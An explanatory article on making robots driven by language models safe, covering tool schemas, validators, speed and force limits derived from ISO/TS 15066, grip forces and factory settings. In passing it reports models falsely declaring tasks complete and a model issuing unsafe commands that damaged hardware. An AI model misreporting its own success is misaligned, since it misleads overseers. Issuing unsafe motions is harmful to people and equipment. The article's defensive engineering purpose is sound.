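# Force and speed limits, tool schemas and pre-execution checks for robots controlled by language models

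## How does a language model control a robot, and what errors does it make?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, including commands for other software. Since the early 2020s, roboticists have connected LLMs to robot arms and mobile bases so that a robot can carry out a request such as "hand me the cup" without being programmed for that specific task. The model's training already covers what a cup is and that people like to receive one upright. But the model may also refer to a cup that isn't on the table, give a height in centimetres to a robot that uses metres, or command an unsafe speed near a person.

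Engineers therefore put safeguards between the model and the motors. Practical safeguards include low default speeds and forces, hard maximums, strict definitions of the commands a model may issue, structured prompts, and programs that test a command before the robot moves. What each safeguard can do depends on where it acts between the request and the motors.

### From request to motor

Suppose the user asks for the cup. The model receives this request, a fixed prompt about the robot, a list of tools, a reading of the arm's current position and, if it is a vision-language model (one that also takes images), pictures from the robot's cameras. A tool is a function that the model can ask other software to run. The tool's schema, its machine-readable definition, lists the arguments, their types and their allowed values. The model answers with a tool call, such as `move_to` with x = 0.42, y =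 −0.10, z = 0.95 and the gripper open. The call is only text, so the arm does not move until other software runs it.

The validator, which is ordinary deterministic code, then checks the call. It can accept the call, reject it and return an error to the model, or clamp it, which means replacing an excessive value with the maximum and continuing. An accepted target goes to a motion planner, which computes a path for the arm's joints. A controller sends that path to the arm point by point, and servo loops inside the arm adjust the motors. The set-up in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) follows this order. Its executor validates the model's targets, plans joint paths with the cuRobo planner and runs them through the robot controller. Then the cameras take new pictures and the model chooses its next call, a cycle that repeats many times for a single cup.

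The stages run at very different speeds. Servo loops in research arms typically run several hundred to a thousand times a second. The layer above, which steps along the planned path, ran at 25 steps a second in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. The planner, the validator and the model each run once per call, and the model is slow. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), each request to Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, took 30 to 150 seconds. Newer models are still slow. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) measured an average of 39.86 seconds per call for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A 30-second locomotion run needed 250 calls, or about two and three-quarter hours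 of waiting, and it worked only because the simulator paused the physics during each call.

The physical world can't be paused while a language model computes its answer, so a model that takes 40 seconds to respond is too slow to limit the force of a contact. When a gripper moving at speed *v* meets a surface of stiffness *k*, the force after time *t* is roughly *F* = *k* × *v* × *t*, as long as nothing gives way. For illustration, at a slow 50 mm/s and a fairly stiff 10 N/mm, the force is 0.5 N after one millisecond (one cycle of a fast servo loop) and 20 N after 40 milliseconds (one step at 25 Hz). It would reach 500 N after one second, but by then the arm would have stopped itself or something would have broken.

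Delays can also cause errors. The Joint Research Team (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, let the simulated world keep running while the model deliberated, and found that its observations could be out of date before the action began. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, encountered a related problem with their planner, OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, which checks for unexpected events only between actions. If a field robot's battery runs low just after a drive begins, the robot may keep travelling away from its charging shelter until the drive ends.

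The robot's controller or a safety-rated function (a limit or stop in the robot's certified safety system), rather than the language model, must therefore handle any response to touch. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists force limits and workspace boundaries among the constraints that a system must enforce regardless of what the language model outputs.

### Tool calls, generated code and direct motion

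Tool calls are one of three ways to let a model drive a robot. Another is to have the model write a program that calls the robot's functions, and then run it. The program can send commands faster than the model could. In a piano-playing test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote a controller that sent 45 joint values to two robot hands every 0.05 seconds, with no model call in between. However, a loop can compute values that don't appear in the program's text, so any check has to be inside the functions that the program calls. Shaji and colleagues preferred tool calls to generated code for a similar reason, as they wanted every behaviour to consist of well-defined actions.

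The remaining way is to output motions directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns images and an instruction into robot motions, often many times a second. Limits on the motion itself still work, but a VLA makes no named requests that could be read or sent back with an error message.

Schemas, validators and error messages apply to tool calls, while a maximum speed set in the controller protects against errors in all three methods of control. The boundary between tool calls and direct motion has blurred in 2026, because the most capable general-purpose models now choose numerical hand positions without a ready-made "grab" skill. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct robot control. The numbers still arrive as structured tool calls, so a validator can check every one.

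*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini-4 Argon, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing it. The models controlled a simulated arm at three levels of reasoning effort, for 1,800 episodes in total. Each model had three tools, `move_to`, `done` and `give_up`. The description of `move_to` gave bounds for every dimension (x and y between −0.6 and 0.6 m, height between 0.42 and 1.6 m), and the prompt included a warning that lower-level software would clamp actions that were out of bounds or too fast. The tool had no speed argument. Software planned a straight line to the target and moved the arm along it at a fixed safe speed. It ran at 20 steps a second and took about eleven steps per call, so each call moved the arm for a little over half a second.

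The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at high effort, finished 44% of its episodes, and the average over all 18 configurations was 22.2%. Success rates were 50 to 58% for putting groceries in a basket, but no model completed either of the two tasks that required putting several objects in specified places. All episodes ran in simulation, where a bad grasp has no physical consequences.

### Six kinds of error

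People who work on software agents use "hallucination" fairly narrowly. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool hallucination as a call to an unregistered tool, or to a real tool with arguments that aren't in any schema. A wider definition is more useful for robots, covering any output that looks plausible but doesn't match the robot, the scene or the instruction. This includes a correctly formatted call to pick up a cup that isn't there.

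A check can catch an error only if it has the information needed to detect it, so it helps to sort errors by that information.

| Error | What the model sends when asked for the cup | What a check would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed argument | The word "high" where the tool expects a height | The tool schema |
| Wrong number or unit | 12 instead of 0.12, for 12 cm | The robot's range; for a small slip, where the cup really is |
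| Object that does not exist | "Pick up the red cup", when the table holds only a blue one | What is in the scene now |
| Wrong tool | "Place", with an empty gripper | What the robot is holding |
| Impossible plan | Fetching the cup from a shelf beyond the arm's reach | The robot's abilities and the effect of each earlier step |
| Valid command, dangerous in context | A correct handover of boiling tea to a toddler | What is in the cup and who is asking |

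Malformed arguments are the easiest errors to handle. Du and colleagues' software rejected any call that lacked a short statement of intent, so the model had to send the call again with one included. Lima and colleagues return the error from an invalid parameter directly to the planner, which can then correct the parameter and retry.

Range checks catch only some of the wrong numbers a model produces. If a model on RoboDojo asks for a height outside 0.7 to 1.565 m, it gets an error and the arm stays still, but a height that is 3 cm off and still within range is accepted. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists 3D distance estimation and object localisation among the things language models do badly, and the numbers a model must supply here are distances and object positions. Conventions also differ between interfaces. In the RoboDojo interface a gripper value of 0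 means closed and 1 means open, while the LIBERO-10 interface uses the reverse. Both values are always in range, so no validator will stop a model that mixes them up from dropping a cup.

A robot may not make the commanded motion even when the number in the command is correct. In the LIBERO-10 runs, the arm covered on average 64 to 72% of the distance the models had commanded, and the models often wrote in their notes that clamping was the cause. Espinola and colleagues confirmed the shortfall from the recorded positions, but this doesn't show what caused it.

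If a language model names an object that doesn't exist, the software should be able to catch the error easily, provided it keeps a list of the objects present. Shaji and colleagues built a grab tool that reports a failure when its target does not exist. It is harder to detect when the model chooses a real object but the wrong one. In one LIBERO-10 episode, Claude Opus 5.5 put the tomato sauce in the basket with a bottle of ketchup instead of the alphabet soup, which it left on the table, and declared the task finished.

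Du and colleagues give the most detailed count of how often this happens. They sorted the failed actions of GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks by cause. Only 0.2% were errors of object, category or order, and the highest share on any one benchmark was 3.3%. In general manipulation, bad grasps were the main cause of failure. The 0.2% includes only actions that contradicted the intent the model had just stated, so it misses cases where the model misreads the request, states the wrong object and then picks it up. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but its labels agreed closely with human labels on 400 actions. The figure is decent evidence that a current frontier model acts on the object it names, but much weaker evidence that it names the object the user wanted.

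The evidence on wrong tool choices is only anecdotal. Lima and colleagues' planner sometimes called its event-checking tool several times in rapid succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. At other times it explained how to do a task without calling an action tool. The team added a second model to detect this and prompt the planner to continue the task.

Language models sometimes propose plans that the robot cannot carry out. When Lima and colleagues asked their field robot for a somersault, the model correctly refused, but then offered driving patterns that the robot could not perform either. When told to put all the objects on the shelf, many of the models that Shaji and colleagues tested in a simulated household tried to pick up a large television. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recount an experiment in Blocksworld,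 a toy planning problem about stacking blocks, in which GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this rate is not a guide to how current models perform.

A valid command can also be dangerous in context. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that no speed or force limit would prevent: mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. More mundane errors are probably more frequent. Lima and colleagues told their planner to check for free space before putting anything down, but in some runs it placed objects without checking. Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-6 Astra from simulation to real arms, then halted the trials because the model repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware.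 Nobody was hurt. The remaining data from those trials are a selective sample, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Models also report success when they have failed, an error the table leaves out because it is not a command. In the LIBERO-10 experiment, the simulator ended each episode as soon as the task was complete, so every call to `done` was a mistake. The models made 287 such calls, about one for every six episodes. Shaji and colleagues found the same error on a task that required the robot to swap two objects. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 runs but reported success in all of them. After a false report of success, the next command is based on incorrect information about the robot's surroundings, though the command itself may look valid.

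These studies used different models, tasks and definitions, and none sorted a single set of commands into all six classes, so they do not show what share of a robot's bad commands a given guardrail would address.

### Rarer, caught, limited

Lima and colleagues asked a real mobile robot for "any tool I can use to screw with" when a power drill and a screwdriver lay on the table. The model chose the screwdriver on the grounds that it was lighter, even though, according to the prompt, its small size made it harder to grasp. The resulting motion would have driven the arm into the table. No check stopped it, so a person pressed the emergency stop.

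The prompt was there to make such a choice *rarer*. A test of the planned motion against the known position of the table could have *caught* it. Had the arm gone ahead, a low maximum force would have *limited* the damage. These are different effects, and a rough formula keeps them apart. Over *N* commands, the expected harm is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *p* is the share of commands that contain an error, *c* the share of those errors that some check catches before motion, and *h* the average harm of an error that gets through. Prompts and schemas mostly act on *p*, because they tell the model what the robot can do. Validators and other pre-execution checks act on *c*. Maximum speeds and forces act on *h*. Samani and Atkeson draw a similar line in their own vocabulary, between "oversight" (checking a contribution before using it) and "latitude" (restricting what the model may choose,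 by means independent of the model).

Some guardrails work in two ways. A schema lowers *p* when the model reads it and raises *c* when a validator enforces it. A maximum can catch an excessive value by rejecting it, or limit the value by clamping it so that the motion goes ahead more slowly.

A default is the value that applies when the model gives none, while a cap is a maximum that holds whatever the model gives. People also often confuse the two. Suppose a tool has an optional speed argument with a default of 0.1 m/s and a cap of 0.25 m/s. If the model leaves the speed out, the arm moves at 0.1 m/s. If the model writes 1.5, only the cap prevents the arm from moving that fast. A default therefore reduces the number of bad values by covering omissions, but it doesn't stop a bad value that the model supplies confidently. Espinola and colleagues were stricter about speed and did not let the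 model set it at all.

Reducing one of the three factors does not necessarily make the robot safer. Halving *p* halves the product only if *c* and *h* stay the same, and they often won't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 commands contain errors. Forty are malformed calls, which the validator rejects, and 10 are valid but dangerous calls, which it accepts. A better prompt that removes 30 of the malformed calls lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%, but 10 dangerous commands still reach the motors.

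It is also a mistake to credit the model with an improvement that comes from the system around it. In the Blocksworld experiment, an external validator returned each invalid plan to GPT-4 with an explanation, and repeating this raised the number of valid plans from 40 to 88 out of 100. The model itself had not become better at planning, and without the validator the number would fall back to 40. Having a check also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. When GPT-4 judged the plans itself in place of the validator, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

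Tests of caps measure how hard a slow arm hits a test plate. This gives a value for *h* in one kind of accident, but doesn't show how often a model causes that accident or anything about the boiling tea. Task success, which most robot papers report, measures none of the three. Zhang and colleagues ran three models through the same action interface and validation, and task success differed about 25-fold despite the identical guardrails: GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of its tasks, GPT-5.5 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%.

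Success rates can hide errors that would matter on hardware. Du and colleagues found that 49.8% of GPT-6 Astra's successful episodes contained at least one failed action, and that the model repaired 57.7% of its failures before the episode ended. Such recovery depends on the first attempt not breaking anything. When the Joint Research Team gave the same model up to ten times the usual number of steps in simulation, its success on RoboDojo roughly tripled. They could not increase success this way on real robots because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to operate in real time.

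## How is a safe default speed or force chosen?

The damage from a wrong move depends on how fast the arm moves, how much mass moves with it, how far it travels before stopping, and how hard it presses on what it touches.

Speed matters most, because kinetic energy (½*mv*²) grows with the square of speed but only in proportion to mass. If an arm behaves like a 12 kg mass at the point of contact, going from 0.25 to 1.5 m/s raises its energy from about 0.4 to 13.5 joules, a factor of 36. Stopping distance also grows faster than speed. If the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within about 3 cm from 0.25 m/s and within about 38 cm from 1.5 m/s.

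### Brief impact and clamping

Safety standards distinguish brief, or transient, contact from sustained, or quasi-static, contact, with the dividing line at half a second. In a transient contact, the arm bumps a hand that is free to move away, so the force lasts only a moment. In a quasi-static contact, the hand is trapped, for example between the gripper and a table, and the arm squeezes it until something stops the motors. Clamping usually involves both, with a peak force when the arm hits the hand and then a steady force for as long as the motors keep pushing.

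*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a free impact had to be 5 to 20 times as fast as a clamping one to cause a critical skin injury.

Braking after contact does little to reduce the peak force. The usual model of a hand is a spring with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so an arm that presses it against a table reaches 140 N, the usual limit for a sustained squeeze, in less than 2 mm. At 0.25 m/s the arm covers that distance in under 8 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues note that systems that sense a collision from the motor currents react too late to reduce the first peak by much, and mainly help with the squeeze that follows. The speed therefore has to be low before the arm touches anyone, and a force limit has to cover the squeeze afterwards.

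### From a tolerable force to a speed

The most common way to turn a tolerable force into a maximum speed comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. It treats the robot arm and the body part as two masses joined by a spring that represents the soft tissue.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation step by step. An arm with effective mass *m*_robot arrives at speed *v* at a body part with mass *m*_body, which is at rest. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed, and at that instant the force is at its peak. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed as *v* × *m*_robot / (*m*_robot + *m*_body). Part of the arm's kinetic energy is still in this shared motion. The rest, ½*μv*²,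 has gone into compressing the tissue, where

1/*μ* = 1/*m*_robot + 1/*m*_body

A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal, with the force at its permitted maximum, gives the speed limit:

*v*_max = *F*_max / √(*μk*)

It makes no difference whether the two then bounce apart or stay together, because the peak force has already passed.

The constants depend on the part of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values, which for the chest are a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. The German accident insurers' association DGUV gives the same stiffness and force limit in its guide for robot installers, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). The 140 N limit applies to clamping. For a brief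 impact, the limit doubles to 280 N, as do the limits for every other part of the body except the head and face.

For a 12 kg arm, *μ* is 9.23 kg and the maximum speed is 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000), or 0.58 m/s. The stiffness must be in N/m (here 25,000) to keep the units consistent.

A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so *μ* falls to 0.57 kg. With the hand's stiffness of 75 N/mm and the same 280 N, the limit is 1.35 m/s. But a hand lying on a table can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat such a body part as infinitely heavy, which makes *μ* equal to the full mass of the robot arm, and they use the lower clamping limit for the force. The speed limit is then 140 / √(12 × 75,000), or 0.15 m/s.

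| Contact with a 12 kg arm | Force limit | Stiffness | Body mass in the formula | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 140 N | 25 N/mm | Infinite | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, in mid-air | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, on a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Infinite | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, free to move back | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

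The speed limit for a free hand is more than twice that for the chest, even though the hand is stiffer, because the robot arm knocks the hand aside. A hand on the table can't move away like this, so its limit is nine times lower.

A lighter arm raises the speed limit most when the person can't move away. Halving the arm's effective mass from 12 kg to 6 kg raises the limit by about 40% for a hand on the table, but by only 2% for a hand in mid-air.

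Many engineers regard 0.25 m/s as a generally safe speed, but the last two plausible contacts with this arm, a hand on the table and a blow to the face, both require a lower speed. Thumm and colleagues raise a similar objection to the final draft of the 2025 standard, whose reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. They argue that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the rule works only for blunt shapes.

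### Where the formula is uncertain

The arm's effective mass is the hardest number to obtain. ISO/TS 15066 adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, so 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load give the 12 kg used here. The true effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the rule often overestimates the mass. Zanella and colleagues agree that the limit is usually too cautious, but they point out that in some postures the true effective mass is larger than the estimate, which makes the calculated speed too high. An engineer therefore can't rely on the estimate to provide a safety margin.

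The specification can also be read in different ways when a body part is clamped. According to Zanella and colleagues, it lowers the force limit but keeps the recoil in the formula, as if the body part could still move. For the hand on the table, this permits 0.68 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s if the formula assumes no recoil, and they warn that it may underestimate the risk. DGUV allows a short peak up to the transient limit during clamping, provided that the force then settles below the sustained limit. If the hand can't recoil, a 280 N peak corresponds to 0.30 m/s. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) describes four ways to read the specification for a contact that is both sudden and constrained. The safest default assumes no recoil and uses the lower force limit, because nobody can tell in advance whether the model will send the gripper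 down on someone's hand.

Because of such uncertainties, DGUV wants installers to measure the force and pressure of the finished set-up rather than rely on a calculation. They drive the robot into a fixed measuring device with a spring that imitates the body part. For this test, the installer has to switch off any speed and force limits that are not safety-rated, including defaults in a language model's tool, or assume the worst case.

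### When pressure is the tighter limit

A force of 140 N from a padded forearm is unpleasant, but the same force through the corner of a metal gripper can cut. DGUV therefore lists both a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body, and a robot has to stay within both.

Whether force or pressure is the tighter limit depends on the contact area. At the breastbone, the limits for clamping are 140 N and 120 N/cm², so pressure is the tighter limit below about 1.2 cm². The palm's pressure limit is 260 N/cm², and pressure is the tighter limit there only below about 0.5 cm². These areas assume even pressure. Real edges concentrate pressure, and because the limit applies to the peak, pressure can be the tighter limit on larger areas too.

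Suppose the arm in the example hits the breastbone with a gripper edge that has an area of 0.2 cm². The pressure limit for a brief impact, 240 N/cm², allows only 48 N, and the formula gives 0.10 m/s instead of 0.58 m/s. This figure is rough because tissue under a narrow edge has a different stiffness. Zanella and colleagues say that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. That holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. DGUV's force limit doesn't rise with area, so once force becomes the tighter limit, a bigger pad doesn't increase the permitted speed.

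DGUV reports that the clamping of hands and forearms determines the speed and force settings in most installations, and that the deciding factor is usually the pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces. If lowering the speed and force isn't enough, it recommends changing the hardware, for example with padding, larger surfaces or an elastic gripper. This matters for a robot that chooses its own objects, because a default speed calculated for a rounded gripper is too fast once the robot picks up a fork.

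### What the limits protect against

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people and recorded the pressure at which pain began. DGUV set the limits at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the people tested began to feel pain at or below the pressure that the table now permits. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. A robot that stays within both limits can still cause pain but should not cause injury.

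Zanella and colleagues note that the Mainz participants were healthy adults, so the thresholds provide little evidence about toddlers or frail 85-year-olds. Thumm and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which clamping with sharp and edged shapes damaged skin at levels that the ISO limits permit.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, keeps the contact model. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of its second part adopts the methods of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own. The new edition uses "collaborative" to describe only an application, meaning the arm together with its gripper, its workpiece and the space around it, and no longer a robot. This makes sense because, in the arithmetic above, the same arm is safe at 0.58 or 0.10 m/s depending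 on the shape of what it holds.

The standard also introduces Class I robots, which are too weak to do much harm. They have at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). These figures describe what the hardware can do at full power, so a strong arm with a low software limit doesn't qualify. In the Mainz data, pain begins above 50 N for every part of the body. For an experimenter connecting a language model to an arm, buying a Class I robot is probably the simplest way to get a safe maximum.

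ISO 10218 was written for factories. The scope of its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. Someone who builds a household robot can use the standard's numbers, but meeting them doesn't make the robot compliant.

### Turning a limit into a default

To choose a default, an engineer lists the contacts that could happen during the task, calculates the speed limit for each and takes the lowest. A hand could well be on the table while the robot fetches a cup, which limits the 12 kg arm to 0.15 m/s. A default of 0.1 m/s leaves some room for error because the clamping force stays below 140 N until the effective mass reaches 26 kg. A cap of 0.25 m/s would be too high, because the formula gives a peak force of 237 N for a hand on the table.

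If the arm could hit someone's face, the default has to be lower still. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a fairly light arm that many laboratories use, without a gripper or payload. The limit is 0.15 m/s if the arm could hit a face that is free to move back, and 0.10 m/s if it could also trap the face against something. A system that reliably tracks people could allow higher speeds when nobody is near, but a fixed default has to be safe for the worst contact the layout permits. DGUV advises keeping the head out of the robot's workspace.

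### How hard to hold a cup

A gripper's default force needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because the gripper will drop a cup it holds too loosely and crush one it holds too tightly.

The lower bound comes from friction. Two fingers press on a cup of mass *m* from opposite sides, each with force *N*. If *f* is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the cup, each finger can support a weight of up to *fN*. To lift the cup with an upward acceleration *a*, the two together have to supply *m*(*g* + *a*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Each finger therefore needs at least

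*N* = *m*(*g* + *a*) / 2*f*

For a 0.3 kg cup, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the required grip force is 0.3 × (9.81 + 2) / (2 × 0.5), or about 3.5 N per finger.

The upper bound depends on the cup. Suppose a flimsy cup buckles at 5 N per finger. The default has to lie between 3.5 and 5 N, and something like 4.2 N would be reasonable. If the arm accelerates at only 0.5 m/s², the minimum falls to 3.1 N and the safe range widens by about 30%. At 8 m/s² the minimum is 5.3 N, so at any grip force the gripper will either drop the cup or crush it. A low default acceleration therefore protects the object even when nobody is near the robot.

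Braking also affects the grip force needed. When an arm stops on its way down, the cup accelerates upward, and a hard stop at 5 m/s² needs 4.4 N per finger. An emergency stop can make the robot drop what it is holding.

Slower movement can't make up for bad estimates of weight or friction. If the same cup contains 0.3 kg of tea, the minimum grip force at an acceleration of 2 m/s² doubles to 7.1 N. If the cup is empty but wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the gripper needs 5.9 N, and even a steady lift takes 4.9 N, which leaves almost no margin before the cup buckles. A language model that guesses weight and friction from a photograph can easily be wrong by this much. For fragile objects, it is better for the gripper to start at a low force and tighten when a sensor detects slipping, because a single default can't suit both an empty cup and a full one.

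### What the factory settings allow

Makers of collaborative arms provide adjustable limits on most of the quantities discussed here. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* describes limits on the speed and force of the tool and the elbow, on the robot's mechanical power and momentum, and on stopping time and distance. The limit on stopping time also restricts speed. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, for example, the arm may move only at speeds from which it can stop in that time. Doosan Robotics offers limits on force, power, speed, momentum and collision detection, and requires a password to change them.

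Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters* also gives the factory values. In these, TCP (tool centre point) means the reference point at the tip of the tool.

| Limit | Hyundai's factory value | Adjustable range | Also adjustable on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP speed | 1,500 mm/s | 1–5,000 mm/s | Universal Robots, Doosan |
| TCP force | 150 N | 50–1,000 N | Universal Robots, Doosan |
| Mechanical power | 350 W | 80–1,000 W | Universal Robots, Doosan |
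| Momentum, without payload | 50 kg·m/s | 50–1,000 kg·m/s | Universal Robots, Doosan |
| Collision sensitivity | 100% | 0–200% | Doosan |
| Stopping time and distance | Not in Hyundai's list | – | Universal Robots |

These values are not conservative for work near people. With them, the 12 kg arm in the example could move at 2.6 times the speed limit for a free impact on the chest and ten times the limit for a hand on the table. The 150 N force setting is slightly above the 140 N clamping limit for the chest and hand, and more than double the 65 N limit for the face. The power and momentum limits wouldn't help, because 150 N at 1.5 m/s is only 225 W, which is below the power limit, and 20 kg of moving parts would have to move at 2.5 m/s or more to reach the momentum limit.

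The reduced mode cuts the speed to 20% of its normal setting. If that setting is left at its factory value, the reduced speed is 300 mm/s, still twice the limit for the hand on the table. Universal Robots' arms run in normal mode by default and switch to reduced mode only when the tool crosses a boundary someone has defined or an input signal triggers the switch.

Manufacturers can't know where a customer will install the arm or what it will hold. Hyundai Robotics tells users to account for stopping time and to keep to a safe speed and payload in a shared workspace. Its *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* sets a maximum of 250 mm/s for manual mode and hand guiding, but this limit doesn't apply to programs running in automatic mode. The factory value is a starting point for an engineer's risk assessment. If someone connects a language model to a new arm without doing that assessment,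 the arm keeps the factory value of 1.5 m/s.

Motion planners have their own defaults. MoveIt is a widely used planner for ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, open-source middleware through which robot programs exchange commands and sensor data). Its setup assistant normally sets the velocity and acceleration scaling factors for a new robot to 0.1. The planner then limits each joint to 10% of its maximum speed and acceleration unless a program sets higher factors.

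This is much more cautious than the arm's factory setting, but it doesn't fix the tool's speed in metres per second. A joint turning at 180 degrees a second moves a tool 0.8 m from the joint at 2.5 m/s, so at 10% the tool moves at 0.25 m/s. The tool moves more slowly when the arm is folded in, and can move faster when several joints turn together. To keep the tool below 0.15 m/s, an engineer has to check its speed along the whole path.

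The scaling factor is also only a default, so any request can raise it to 1. If a program fills in MoveIt's request message directly and leaves the scaling field at zero, the planner treats the zero as "not set" and uses full speed. A tool that passes the model's arguments straight into such a message would therefore run the robot at full speed whenever the model leaves out the speed. The code behind the tool should always write the scaling factor itself, even when the model doesn't specify a speed.

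## What happens when a speed cap stands between the model and the motors?

A default speed applies only when the model leaves the speed out. Suppose instead that the model outputs a call to move the 12 kg arm 0.6 m to a cup at 1.5 m/s, ten times the speed that is safe when a hand may be on the table. Software with a cap of 0.15 m/s can clamp the speed (lower it to the cap), reject the call, or stop the robot.

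### Clamp, reject or stop

If the software clamps the speed, the arm still reaches the cup but takes 4 seconds instead of 0.4. When a command specifies a target position, the clamp changes only how long the move takes, and if the tool replies only after the arm arrives, the model just waits longer. The clamp causes problems when a later step depends on timing. A program that waits 0.4 seconds and then closes the gripper would close it after the arm had moved 6 cm, 54 cm short of the cup.

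Clamping causes more problems when a command specifies a velocity and a duration, as commands to mobile bases often do. A base told to move at 1.5 m/s for 2 seconds should travel 3 m, but if its speed is clamped to 0.15 m/s, it travels 0.3 m. If the model plans its next step as though the base had travelled the full 3 m, that step starts 2.7 m off.

Clamping can also change the robot's path. A base that drives at *v* = 1 m/s while turning at *ω* = 1 rad/s follows a circle of radius *v*/*ω*, or 1 m. If the software cuts the forward speed to 0.25 m/s and leaves the turn rate unchanged, the radius shrinks to 0.25 m. If it cuts both to a quarter, the robot follows the original circle but takes four times as long.

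If the tool doesn't report clamping, the model can't detect any of this without checking the sensors. Even then it may misread the cause, as in the LIBERO-10 runs, where the models attributed the arm's shortfalls to clamping without evidence. To fix this, after each motion the tool can return the requested speed, the applied speed and the position reached, which adds a line of text and no extra model call.

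If the software rejects the call, the arm stays still and the model gets an error such as "speed 1.5 exceeds the maximum of 0.15 m/s". Calling again takes a second or two with a fast model and about 40 seconds with GPT-6 Astra. The delay is worthwhile when the plan depended on the excessive speed. If the model requested 1.5 m/s because the cup was rolling towards the edge of the table, clamping the speed would make the arm arrive too late, whereas an error lets the model choose another action. Rejection is also better for absurd values. A speed of 100 probably means the model is using millimetres, in which case the rest of the call needs checking too.

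When the robot is already moving, rejecting a new command does not end the old one. If a base is rolling forward and the validator rejects a turn away from a person as too fast, the base may keep rolling until the earlier command expires. An engineer therefore has to decide what the robot does between a rejection and the next valid call.

Stopping makes most sense when sensors show the robot moving faster than the cap, because this means the earlier safeguards have failed. If the arm is standing still, an excessive request only needs to be rejected. Stopping can also cause harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports an evaluation in which VLAs interrupted in the middle of prohibited tasks showed unsafe responses, such as dropping a held bottle. Its proposed training method teaches the robot to keep holding the bottle.

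*HazardArena* (2026) implements refusal as a zero-motion command, with the option of opening the gripper. It applies this mainly before the robot commits to the risky part of the task, because later interventions can be physically unstable. For example, opening the gripper is sensible when it has just closed around a knife on a table, but it would drop a bottle held in mid-air.

Some systems respond more gradually. The force and torque monitor in *PaCo-VLA* (2026) can slow the arm, make it retreat or stop it. During recovery, the controller lowers the arm's stiffness and raises its damping, so the arm yields when something pushes it.

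### Where to put the cap

The same number covers different things depending on which layer enforces it.

| Layer | What its cap covers | What can get past it | What the model finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Calls to that server's tools | Other tools, generated code, other programs | An error or a report, if the programmer provides one |
| Middleware | Every program that uses the capped channel | Commands sent through another channel | Usually nothing |
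| Controller | Every command that passes through that controller | Other controllers, and motion that differs from the command | Usually nothing |
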